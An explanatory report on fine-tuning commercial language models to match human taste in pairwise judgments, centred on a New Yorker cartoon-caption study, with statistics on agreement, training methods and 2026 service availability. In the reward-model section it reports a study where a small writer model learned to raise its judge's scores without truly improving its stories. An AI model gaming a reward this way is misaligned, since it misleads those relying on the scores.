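# Fine-tuning commercial language models on small sets of human preferences for subjective tasks, and whether they learn a subgroup's taste

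## What does it mean for a model to agree with human taste?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can compare pieces of writing as well as produce them. Researchers can ask a model to pick the better of two jokes, short stories or product descriptions, then check how often people make the same choice. Some companies that sell access to these models have also let customers train them further on their own data. Someone with a few thousand human judgments can therefore try to bring a model's choices closer to those of the people who judged. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a public ranking of New Yorker cartoon captions.

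Such a check is harder for taste than for arithmetic. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call a task subjective when people can hold different and equally valid beliefs about the right answer. Disagreement alone does not make a task subjective, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeProfile*. Two people may disagree about the year a bridge opened, but a record will show which of them is wrong. A task is subjective when competent judges disagree and no outside check can settle the matter. The usual examples are humour, beauty and the quality of a story, and hate speech is another. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document is at the objective end, where a dissenting answer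 is probably a mistake. At the subjective end, people have to draw on their own background and beliefs to answer, and there is no single correct label.

How much people disagree also depends on what they think they are being asked. Röttger and colleagues split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, pairs of members agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. Agreement was 72.5% in the group given only a short definition of hate speech and 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines raised agreement by replacing the members' own opinions with a single one. Guidelines for judging jokes could do the same, but a model trained on the resulting labels would learn the guidelines rather than what people find funny.

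People may disagree about which of two texts is better because they give different weight to qualities they mostly agree are there. Cao and colleagues had seven people compare pairs of chatbot responses, both overall and on single attributes such as how specific a response was. The raters agreed on 62.1% of the overall choices and 92.3% of the attribute judgments. The 62.1% isn't a guide to how often people ordinarily disagree, because AI judges had already split on 21 of the 23 cases.

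### Measuring agreement

The standard unit of measurement is the pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two items is better. Judges can also give scores, but one may give a seven where another would give a five, and models also differ in how they use scales. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, tried to correct model scores by adjusting their overall distribution to match that of human scores. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on one dataset but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on another, and they concluded that comparisons were the better approach. However, a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner was, and a model's choices may not form a consistent ranking. It may choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A.

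Agreement, or accuracy, is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the item that the human reference prefers. Guessing gives 50%, so a score of 75% is only halfway from guessing to perfection. A judge that always picks the first item also scores 50%, provided the researchers shuffle the order. They need to shuffle it because order can affect an AI judge's choice. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that three AI judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when the two responses swapped places.

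These figures assume that a judge must pick one of two answers. Agreement usually drops when judges can also answer "tie". Zheng and colleagues (2023), whose numbers *MindTailor* (2026) uses for comparison, found that human judges agreed with each other about 81% of the time with ties excluded and 63% with ties included.

Perfection itself is usually out of reach, because the people who supply the reference disagree with one another. Suppose that on every pair 80% of judges prefer one item and 20% the other, and that each judge decides independently. Two judges drawn at random agree if both side with the majority or both with the minority:

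0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

So two competent humans agree on only 68% of pairs. (The five cartoon experts in the caption study agreed with one another at nearly this rate, 67.7%, on the harder of its two tests.) A model that always picked the majority's item would match a randomly drawn judge 80% of the time. No method that knows nothing about the particular judge can do better, so 80% is the ceiling, meaning the highest agreement anyone could reach against a given reference.

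The ceiling depends on the reference. If the reference is the majority vote of five judges, the same model scores about 94%, because the majority of five people drawn at random will differ from the wider majority about one time in seventeen. If the reference is a ranking built from thousands of votes, the ceiling is close to 100% except on the nearest ties. A model can therefore agree with a majority vote more often than people agree with each other, without having superhuman taste. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) studied how persuasive readers found short arguments. Two participants agreed on 56.0% of pairs, while an AI judge matched the majority vote on 72.0%. By the arithmetic above, people who agree with each other 56% of the time side with the wider majority on at most about 67% of pairs. The AI judge was probably a somewhat better guide to the group's preferences than a typical participant,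 but by less than the comparison of 72 with 56 suggests.

Raw percentages are also hard to compare across tasks, because chance does not always produce 50%. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance. For the two judges above:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

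A kappa of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. Correcting for chance can greatly lower the score. The 73.9% agreement on hateful posts would give a kappa of 0.48 if chance agreement were 50%, but Röttger and colleagues report 0.20. That implies chance agreement of about 67%, which arises when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who both answer "not hateful" nearly every time will agree on most posts, even if they don't read them.

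Low kappa values are normal in this field. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for a widely used collection of emotion labels and 0.46 for one of hate speech. If the labels were factual, values this low would be a reason to suspect careless labelling. On a subjective task they may reflect how much people differ, but carelessness also lowers kappa, and kappa alone can't show which is the cause.

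### The crowd, the subgroup and the individual

None of this specifies which people's judgments the model is compared with. There are three possible targets, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the others.

The pooled crowd is the most common target because it is the easiest to define. Researchers collect everyone's votes and keep one answer per pair. This may be the right target for a magazine that has to print one caption for all its readers, but a pooled answer can hide disagreement. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) compares two sets of four photographs, all with an average beauty rating near the middle of a seven-point scale. Ratings clustered around that average for the first set, which showed a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house, but tended to gather at the low and high ends for the second, which included a bull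 terrier and a plate of tacos. A model that predicted the average would be right about the average for both sets, but relatively few people felt that way about the tacos.

A subgroup is a part of the judging population that shares a demographic trait, a kind of expertise or simply a taste. The choice of group can change which response counts as better. Jha measured this effect using a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had compared the same chatbot responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this as a lower bound because requiring agreement within each group tends to select easier pairs. All three AI judges in the study agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. A claim that a model "agrees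 with humans 70% of the time" therefore depends partly on which humans were chosen as judges.

The last possible target is one person's taste. Researchers who study aesthetics separate shared taste from private taste, the terms used in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. Pombo and colleagues report a common finding that individual idiosyncrasy explains at least half of the variance in aesthetic judgments. If that also holds for jokes and stories, a model trained only on the crowd's preferences will miss much of what any one reader likes. Aiming at one person allows a higher maximum score, since only that person's own inconsistency limits it, but leaves very little data to learn from. Groups are an awkward compromise. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that narrow groups run short of data, while broad ones blur the differences among their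 members.

The choice of target matters mainly when people's tastes differ, because it then determines whose tastes the model satisfies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. A model trained on the pooled preferences will learn to be direct with everyone.

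### Adapting a model, and why it matters

There are three common ways to move a model towards a target. Persona prompting instructs the model to judge as a described person or audience would, such as an editor of the New Yorker. With in-context examples, the prompt shows a handful of pairs with the preferred item marked, then the pair to be judged. Neither method changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing the model's training on examples with the desired answer. It can use thousands of judgments, while a prompt typically holds a few.

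Predicting human taste matters beyond caption contests because developers now use models as judges throughout their work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sorts these uses into grading other models, improving them during training, and building datasets. One project may combine several. *DKL* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models the contents of books, used a Llama model to rate question-and-answer pairs for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and discarded every pair that scored below a perfect ten. That cut the larger of its two test sets from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. A newer Llama model then graded the trained systems' answers. Accuracy can be checked independently in a case like this, but clarity and usefulness are closer to taste. For those qualities, the preferences of one family of models helped determine both the test's contents and the systems' results.

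A judge's agreement with human taste matters more when its verdicts are used to train a model. A computer can check a model's work on a mathematics problem against the correct answer, but a short story has no correct answer. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes how developers have turned to AI judges instead. Such a judge is one kind of reward model, which scores outputs so that another model can learn to earn higher scores. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, Opus's scores for the stories rose at first but fell within a few hundred training steps, as the writer learned to raise the judge's scores in ways that did not raise Opus's. Even stopping at the best point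 gave only 8% of the improvement that came from training on Opus's own scores.

That experiment used an AI expert with one fairly consistent set of standards. Human audiences are less consistent, and a judge trained on their votes will reproduce whatever mixture of tastes those votes contain. In *LLJ Cards*, a checklist for people who use models as judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) recommend that users state whose values their criteria embed. Two questions remain about fine-tuning on human preferences. The first is how much closer to human judges a few thousand comparisons bring a commercial model, beyond what a good prompt achieves. The second is whether the model learns only the majority's taste or also that of the groups who disagree with the majority.

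## How is a commercial model fine-tuned on pairwise rankings?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples that pair an input with the desired answer. Any two items from a ranking can be made into such an example. The input is a question about which item is better, and the desired answer is the one ranked higher.

### From a ranking to a training file

Researchers first choose which ranks to compare. Captions with neighbouring ranks make poor examples because a handful of votes could have reversed their order, so it is safer to pair a caption with a much lower-ranked one. Zhou and colleagues paired captions ranked 1–10 with those ranked 1000–1009, and captions ranked 30–39 with those ranked 300–309. For each cartoon, they randomly drew ten of the 100 possible pairs from each of these two sets, which gave 5,580 pairs over 279 cartoons.

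Each pair then becomes a prompt with a one-letter answer. Here is an invented example:

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | You are a judge for a cartoon caption contest. Choose the funnier caption. Answer with A or B and nothing else. |
| Cartoon | A dentist leans over a patient who is wearing a full suit of armour. |
| Caption A | "That is a lot of armour for a check-up." |
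| Caption B | "And how long have you been nervous about dentists?" |
| Desired answer | B |

Suppose caption B ranked 4th and caption A ranked 1,006th. The example doesn't record the size of that gap, so the letter would be the same if B had won by much less.

The better caption should be option A in half the examples and option B in the other half. If it always came first, the model could get every training pair right by answering A, and would score perfectly on a test set with the same flaw. Randomizing the order within each pair makes the split roughly even, while including every pair in both orders makes it exactly even but doubles the amount of training.

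Researchers also need to set aside whole cartoons for testing, rather than individual pairs. Pairs from one cartoon can share a caption, so if they were split between the training and test sets, the model could choose a caption because it remembered that caption winning. Zhou and colleagues kept 100 cartoons out of training for this reason or a similar one. Anyone who plans to train several versions and keep the best needs a third group of cartoons, usually called a validation set, to choose between them, because using the test cartoons to choose would fit the model to the test.

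The finished file has one example per line. Microsoft requires at least ten examples and recommends hundreds or thousands, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, its guide to the Foundry service. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job, which takes minutes to hours. Microsoft warns that the tuned model may do worse if its standing instruction later differs from the one in the training file. This makes it risky to train a judge with one instruction and then ask it to play different personas.

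Researchers measure how often the tuned model agrees with the ranking on the held-out pairs. They should also test the original model on the same pairs with the same prompt, since the difference between the two scores is the gain from training.

### What the training changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. After the prompt above, nearly all the probability should fall on the two tokens A and B. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the desired letter more likely. It does so by reducing a quantity called the loss:

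L = −Σ log p(correct letter | prompt)

The sum runs over the training pairs, and the logarithm is natural. If the model starts by giving the right letter a probability of 0.55, the loss on that pair is −log 0.55 = 0.60. Raising the probability to 0.85 cuts the loss to 0.16. A model that always gave each letter 0.50 would have a loss of 0.69 per pair, so an average clearly below 0.69 on new cartoons means the model has learned something useful. A confident mistake produces a large loss, such as 3.00 when the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.05.

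The loss also determines which pairs influence the model most. If p is the probability the model gives the right letter, each pair widens the gap between the two letters' scores in proportion to 1 − p, so a pair has three times as much effect when p is 0.55 as when it is 0.85. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong, including any where it disagrees with the label because the crowd was divided.

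The service makes these adjustments one batch at a time. Microsoft's automatic setting puts 0.2% of the examples in each batch, which for 5,580 pairs would be about 11 pairs per batch and roughly 500 adjustments in one pass through the data (an epoch). After each epoch, the service saves a copy of the model and reports its loss on the validation set. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model has begun to memorise its examples, and an earlier copy will probably be the better judge.

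### Judges without scores

This loss is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning comparisons into a ranking. Bradley–Terry gives each item i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Items with equal scores each win half the time, a difference of 0.20 gives the higher-scoring item a 55% chance of winning, and a difference of 1.73 gives it 85%. Researchers can use this function to train a reward model, which reads one caption at a time and gives it a score. Training widens the gap between winners' and losers' scores by reducing the loss, −log σ(s_winner − s_loser). Widening the gap on one pair from 0.20 to 1.73 reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.16, the same figures as for the A/B judge.

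However, the A/B judge reads both captions together and doesn't score them separately, so its answers on different pairs need not fit a single ranking. Under Bradley–Terry, if caption X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, X must beat Z 84% of the time. An A/B judge could still pick Z over X. Its answer may also change when the captions swap places, whereas separate scores stay the same in either order.

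The lack of scores makes it harder to sort many items. A reward model can rank 100 captions by reading each one once. Comparing every caption with every other takes 4,950 judgments, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Researchers can fit Bradley–Terry scores to the judge's choices, but the resulting ranking will hide any contradictions in those choices.

One advantage of a direct judge is that it can detect when two captions make the same joke and one makes it better. It also suits commercial fine-tuning services, which mostly train models to produce text, because it outputs a letter. A reward model outputs a number instead, which usually requires access to the model's internals.

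### Training a judge and training a writer

The same ranking can train a model to write captions instead of judging them. The prompt then contains only the cartoon, without the two captions, and the answer is a caption instead of a letter. SFT can train this model on the winning captions, but it doesn't use the losing ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred output, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. OpenAI recommends the method in its guide for subjective qualities such as tone and style. In effect, DPO is Bradley–Terry with a particular choice of score. The score of an output is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the output has become since training began. For a prompt x, a preferred output w and a non-preferred output l, the loss is

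L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( p(w|x) / p_ref(w|x) ) − log( p(l|x) / p_ref(l|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training and p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.

Customers could also use DPO to train a judge, by making the right letter the preferred output and the wrong letter the non-preferred one. Let m be the log-odds of the right letter, log( p(right) / p(wrong) ), and let m_ref be its value before training. The DPO loss then shrinks to

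L_DPO = −log σ( β (m − m_ref) )

If A and B share all the probability between them, the SFT loss for the same pair is

L_SFT = −log σ(m)

SFT trains the model to give the right answer, whereas DPO trains it to favor the right answer more than the original model did. Under DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, so a pair the original model got right 10% of the time at first pushes the model as hard as one it got right 90% of the time. Under SFT, the pair at 10% would push nine times as hard as the pair at 90%. This is a good reason to prefer SFT for a judge, whose final answers matter more than its improvement. Zhou and colleagues chose SFT because their task had only two possible outputs.

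The setting β controls how far the model must move to reduce the loss by a given amount. Lowering a pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.16 requires shifting the log-odds by 1.73/β, which is 0.87 when β is 2 and 17.3 when β is 0.1. OpenAI lets customers choose a value between 0 and 2 or leave the choice to the platform. It describes high values as conservative, because they favour the model's previous behaviour, and low values as more aggressive. A shift of 17.3 would leave an A/B judge almost certain of its answer, so its probabilities would be poor estimates of how many people share the preference.

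DPO can also cost more. The billing formula in Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* counts each prompt twice and adds the outputs. A judge's examples are nearly all prompt, so Google would bill for almost twice as many tokens as the examples contain.

To train a model that writes, OpenAI and Google both recommend supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred outputs, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Post-training an LLM with human data*, Bhatia (2026) describes a small project of this kind at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, to make the open-weight model Qwen3-8B answer questions like a helpful pirate. Ten people rewrote 100 of the model's answers in pirate style, and Prolific used the rewrites for SFT. The tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and five people judged which answer in each pair was more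 helpful. All 5,000 judgments came in within two and a half hours.

The project trained only on pairs where at least four of the five judges agreed. As Bhatia points out, disagreement is itself data when the target is subjective, and a filter like this would remove much of the evidence that tastes differ. Dropping the 3–2 splits makes sense when everyone is supposed to judge the same quality. By the end of training, the model separated preferred from non-preferred answers with 100% accuracy on its training batches, which Bhatia treats as a possible sign of memorisation.

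Zhou and colleagues also propose using their judge in reinforcement learning, to train a caption-writing model on the judge's verdicts. That model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as Qwen3-8B did in the short-story experiment.

### What the customer can't see or control

Fine-tuning services often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. Microsoft uses the best-known version of this technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

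The rank limits how complicated the change can be. Bhatia's project used rank 16 because it was changing the model's style rather than adding a new ability. It isn't clear whether learning an audience's sense of humour is more like a change of style or a new ability. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that LoRA is cheaper and needs less data than full fine-tuning, but that full fine-tuning may give better quality.

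Google's preference-tuning customers can choose an adapter size between 1 and 16. Microsoft's guide to SFT instead lists settings for the batch size, the number of epochs, a multiplier on the size of each adjustment, and the random seed. Customers of a closed model don't receive its weights, so they can't inspect what changed. They also can't check its original training data. In the caption study, for example, outsiders can't rule out that GPT-4o had already been trained on some of the winning captions, which were public.

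The provider also decides whether the tuned model may run. OpenAI tests each one on 13 categories of harmful output, including hate and sexual content, and blocks the model if it fails too often in any of them. A model trained to write risqué jokes could be blocked this way.

### Who can still do this in December 2026?

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also shut out organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, along with every model tuned from them. A GPT-4.1 judge trained on the last permitted day would therefore work for about eight days. OpenAI had already scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal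 on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to newer models that need less fine-tuning.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, said it would be the only company offering GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026. Under its June 2026 schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and use the resulting models until 1 October 2027. The dates for GPT-4.1 are about two weeks later. New customers lost the option to fine-tune either model when the base models retired in October 2026, so repeating the caption study on GPT-4o probably requires an existing Microsoft account.

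As of May 2026, Microsoft offered fine-tuning of GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, only in a private preview and only by reinforcement fine-tuning. In that method, the model generates answers and a grader scores them. It could suit a judge that reasons before choosing, because the grader can check the letter of the chosen option without prescribing the reasoning.

Google now has the most up-to-date closed models for this purpose. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, SFT became generally available for three small Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The notes up to 23 November don't list tuning for Gemini 4. Google also offers preference tuning, which uses DPO, according to *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference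 tuning* applies it to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Amazon offers a narrower choice of closed models to fine-tune. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models, and only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are becoming the main alternative. AWS added SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning on SageMaker AI for models that include Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). It also extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models on its Bedrock service (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Bhatia's project used Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines.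 Microsoft (2026) offers hosting for models with custom weights through another company, Fireworks AI.

Researchers who train an open-weight model themselves can choose the rank, change the loss, or have the model output a score instead of one of the two letters and train it as a true Bradley–Terry reward model. They can also keep the trained model. Once the last GPT-4o deployments close, nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft will be able to run the caption study's judge, but anyone with a copy of a judge built on public weights will still be able to use it.

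## How much did fine-tuning improve the ranking of New Yorker cartoon captions?

Each week the New Yorker publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. An average contest attracts about 6,000 captions. The magazine's staff remove entries that are offensive, contain personal details or aren't funny. The rest go to a website where visitors rate one caption at a time as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", and the editors use the ratings when they choose three finalists. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released about 284 million ratings from 365 of these contests.

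A caption's rank depends on its average rating, with 3 points for funny, 2 for somewhat funny and 1 for unfunny. Most captions score low. The average across the dataset is 1.21, and even captions in the top ten average 1.82, just below "somewhat funny".

Voters rate captions individually, so each pair in the caption study records which caption had the higher average rating, even though more people might prefer the other one. Suppose 40% of voters rate caption A funny (3 points) and 60% rate it unfunny (1 point), while 75% rate caption B somewhat funny (2 points) and 25% rate it unfunny. A ranks higher, with an average of 1.80 to B's 1.75. But if people's ratings of the two captions are unrelated, 45% of them prefer B and only 40% prefer A.

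The website doesn't show every caption equally often. It uses a bandit algorithm, which gives more trials to the options that have done best so far. For a caption with N ratings and an average of m, the basic version calculates

score = m + √( 2 ln(4N²) / N )

and shows the caption with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It adds 0.49 points for a caption with 85 ratings but only 0.19 for one with 821, so a caption that had bad luck with its early voters gets another chance. In practice, captions in the top 5% received 821 ratings on average, and captions in the bottom half about 85. The dataset's totals imply about 100 ratings for a typical caption in between.

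In a contest with 6,000 captions, the top 5% ends at rank 300. A caption ranked around 1,000th probably has a little over 100 ratings, enough to estimate its average score to within about a tenth of a point. Its average should usually be much further than that from a top-ten caption's, so nearly all the labels on the easier test, 10-vs-1000, should reflect the crowd's view. Labels on the harder test, 30-vs-300, are less certain because the captions' averages are closer together, although these captions usually have more ratings.

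### Earlier benchmarks

Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) were the first to test large language models on the New Yorker caption contest at scale, using 704 cartoons from 14 years, in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* In one task, the model had to tell a high-quality caption from an okay one. The high-quality caption was either an editors' finalist or one of the crowd's top five, and they scored the two kinds separately. Where crowd ratings existed, the okay caption came from the middle third of the ratings.

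| Judge | Crowd favourites (%) | Editors' finalists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, fine-tuned on captions alone | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned with cartoon descriptions | 62.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3, five examples in the prompt | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, five examples in the prompt | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Three people | 83.7 | 64.6 |

The fine-tuned GPT-3 beat the prompted GPT-3 by about 10 points on the crowd's favourites and 15 on the editors', though they were different versions of the model. GPT-4 beat the fine-tuned GPT-3 on the crowd's favourites without fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 at the time, so Hessel and colleagues couldn't test whether fine-tuning would help a stronger model as much.

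In the first two rows, T5-11B, a smaller model from Google, picked the better caption 59.4% of the time on crowd favourites without any information about the cartoon. Adding a description of the cartoon raised that by only 2.9 points, so some of what separates good captions from mediocre ones must be in the wording alone.

Zhang and colleagues later introduced the pairs used in the easier test. Each pair has one caption ranked 1–10 and one ranked 1000–1009. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly on 67% of 200 such pairs. Paid crowd workers who saw the cartoons were right on only 61%, probably because one person's taste often differs from the crowd's.

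### Training GPT-4o on the crowd's ranking

Zhou and colleagues randomly set aside 100 of their 379 cartoons for testing and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 5,580 caption pairs from the other 279. The results are consistent with each of the two tests using 1,000 pairs, or ten per cartoon.

GPT-4o received a literal description of each cartoon instead of the image, along with a description of what was strange about it and the two captions. In the main version, it also received an explanation of why each caption was funny, written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The prompt for each explanation referred to "the winning caption" whether the caption had ranked 1st or 1,000th, so its wording didn't reveal the answer.

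For comparison, the original GPT-4o received the same descriptions and explanations, along with five solved examples and an instruction to judge as the magazine's audience would. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the crowd's ranking.

| Judge | 10-vs-1000 (%) | 30-vs-300 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.3 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4 | 59.7 |
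| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Five experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o with explanations raised agreement by 13.4 percentage points on the easier test and 6.8 on the harder one. Its error rate fell by nearly half on the easier test, from 28.7% of pairs to 15.3%. On the harder test it fell by only about a sixth, and the tuned model still chose the lower-ranked caption in 37% of pairs.

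The paper gives standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points for these GPT-4o results. They match what 1,000 unrelated pairs would give, but each cartoon appears in ten pairs. A model that misunderstands a cartoon will probably get several of that cartoon's pairs wrong. Hessel and colleagues saw this kind of clustering when they asked models to match captions to cartoons. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same cartoon. The standard error on the 84.7% result would grow from 1.1 points to 1.6 if r were 0.1, and to 2.2 if r were 0.3.

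The gain on the easier test is large enough to remain clear after any plausible correction. The 6.8-point gain on the harder test would be a little over two standard errors if r were 0.1, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than reported. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because the two versions of GPT-4o judged the same pairs, so some of the shared difficulty would cancel out. Zhou and colleagues also report only one result for each version of the tuned model, so it's unclear how much the accuracy would vary if they repeated the training.

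### Descriptions, explanations and preference training

Training on human preferences was only one of three changes that benefited the tuned model. The others were better descriptions of the cartoons and the explanations from o1-preview.

GPT-4o had written the original cartoon descriptions, and reviewers found faults in 89 of the 379. It had described a turtle facing a snake in a cartoon that showed two snakes meeting, one of them still swallowing a calf-like animal. The reviewers told GPT-4o what was wrong and had it try again until each description was accurate. With the corrected descriptions, accuracy on the easier test rose from 70% to 73% for prompted GPT-4o and from 81.3% to 84.7% for the tuned model.

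If the whole 3.4-point gain came from the 23.5% of cartoons with faulty descriptions, accuracy on those cartoons must have risen by about 14 points. That seems plausible, since a judge wrongly told that the cartoon shows a turtle will miss any joke about the snake's meal.

The explanations had a smaller effect on the prompted model than on the tuned one. The prompted model's accuracy was 73% without explanations, 76% with o1-preview's and 71% with GPT-4o's. Even with 1,000 pairs per condition, a three-point difference would be only about one and a half standard errors. With o1-preview's explanations, the tuned model gained 5.3 points on the easier test and 3.3 on the harder one. This may be because an explanation identifies the kind of joke, but only the training pairs show which kinds this crowd likes.

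How much the preference training itself contributed depends on which prompted result serves as the baseline. The paper reports thirteen for GPT-4o with o1-preview's explanations, ranging from 70.2% to 76.5%. One is the 76% from the experiment on explanations. The other twelve come from a comparison of personas, which tested most of them on only 200 pairs. These twelve include the 71.3% in the main comparison, where GPT-4o was instructed to judge as the audience would.

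| Comparison on 10-vs-1000 | Prompted (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 73 | 79.4 | 6.4 |
| With explanations, experiment on explanations | 76 | 84.7 | 8.7 |
| With explanations, main comparison | 71.3 | 84.7 | 13.4 |

For someone deciding whether to pay for fine-tuning, 8.7 points is a more useful estimate than 13.4, because they would compare fine-tuning with the best prompt they could find. Using the highest score for any persona, 76.5%, would give almost the same gain, 8.2 points. The 8.7 is less certain than the 13.4, though, because the paper doesn't give a sample size or standard error for the 76%. The paper's abstract implies a larger gain, from 67% to 84.7%, but that comparison also changes the model and the test pairs, because 67% was GPT-4 Turbo's score on the 200 pairs used by Zhang and colleagues.

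The first public version of the paper, from February 2025, has some different numbers. In that version, Zhou and colleagues reported that the tuned model with explanations scored 82.4% on the easier test and 63.2% on the harder one, against 67.3% and 53.9% for prompted GPT-4o. The results for the tuned model without explanations were the same as in the final paper. The gain from fine-tuning on the easier test fell from 15.1 points in the first version to 13.4 in the final one, even though the tuned model's accuracy rose. On the harder test, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 6.8.

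A better prompt probably explains the higher baseline. The final paper tested two additional instructions, and one of them produced the 71.3%. The rise in the tuned model's accuracy is harder to explain. In the first version, correcting the descriptions improved the tuned model by only 1.1 points, from 81.3% to 82.4%. The final paper keeps the 81.3% but reports an improvement of 3.4 points, without explaining the change, so the estimate of how much the corrections helped is uncertain.

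### Did the model reach expert level?

Zhou and colleagues say their result matches that of world-renowned experts. The five experts included cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts involved with the caption contest. One was Bob Mankoff, a former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest and is an author of the paper. Each expert judged two pairs of captions for each of 50 test cartoons. One pair had the captions ranked 1 and 1000, and the other had those ranked 30 and 300.

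The experts had some advantages over the model. They saw the actual cartoons, and their easier pairs always included the top-ranked caption, while the model's winning captions came from anywhere in the top ten.

However, the experts were told to choose the funniest caption, while the model had learned from thousands of examples which captions the crowd rated higher. Experts were marked wrong when they preferred the less popular caption, so their 78% average measures how closely their own taste matched the crowd's. A cartoon editor who tried to guess the crowd's favourite might well have done better, but nobody in the study tried this.

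The comparison is also too small to show that the model matches the experts. The experts' majority vote was right on 42 of 50 easier pairs, or 84.0%, with a standard error of 5.2 points. The model's lead of 0.7 points is consistent with a true difference from about 10 points in the experts' favour to 11 in the model's. On the harder test, the majority was right on 33 of 50 pairs and the model was three points behind, with a standard error of 6.8 points.

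The evidence that the model beat the average expert is stronger on the easier test, where it led by 6.7 points, than on the harder one, where it led by 1.4. The paper gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the experts' average on the easier test, which treats their 250 answers as independent. But all five experts judged the same 50 pairs and probably found many of the same ones difficult. Allowing for this could raise the standard error to about 4 points. The model probably agreed with the crowd more often than the average expert did, but its 6.7-point lead could still be luck.

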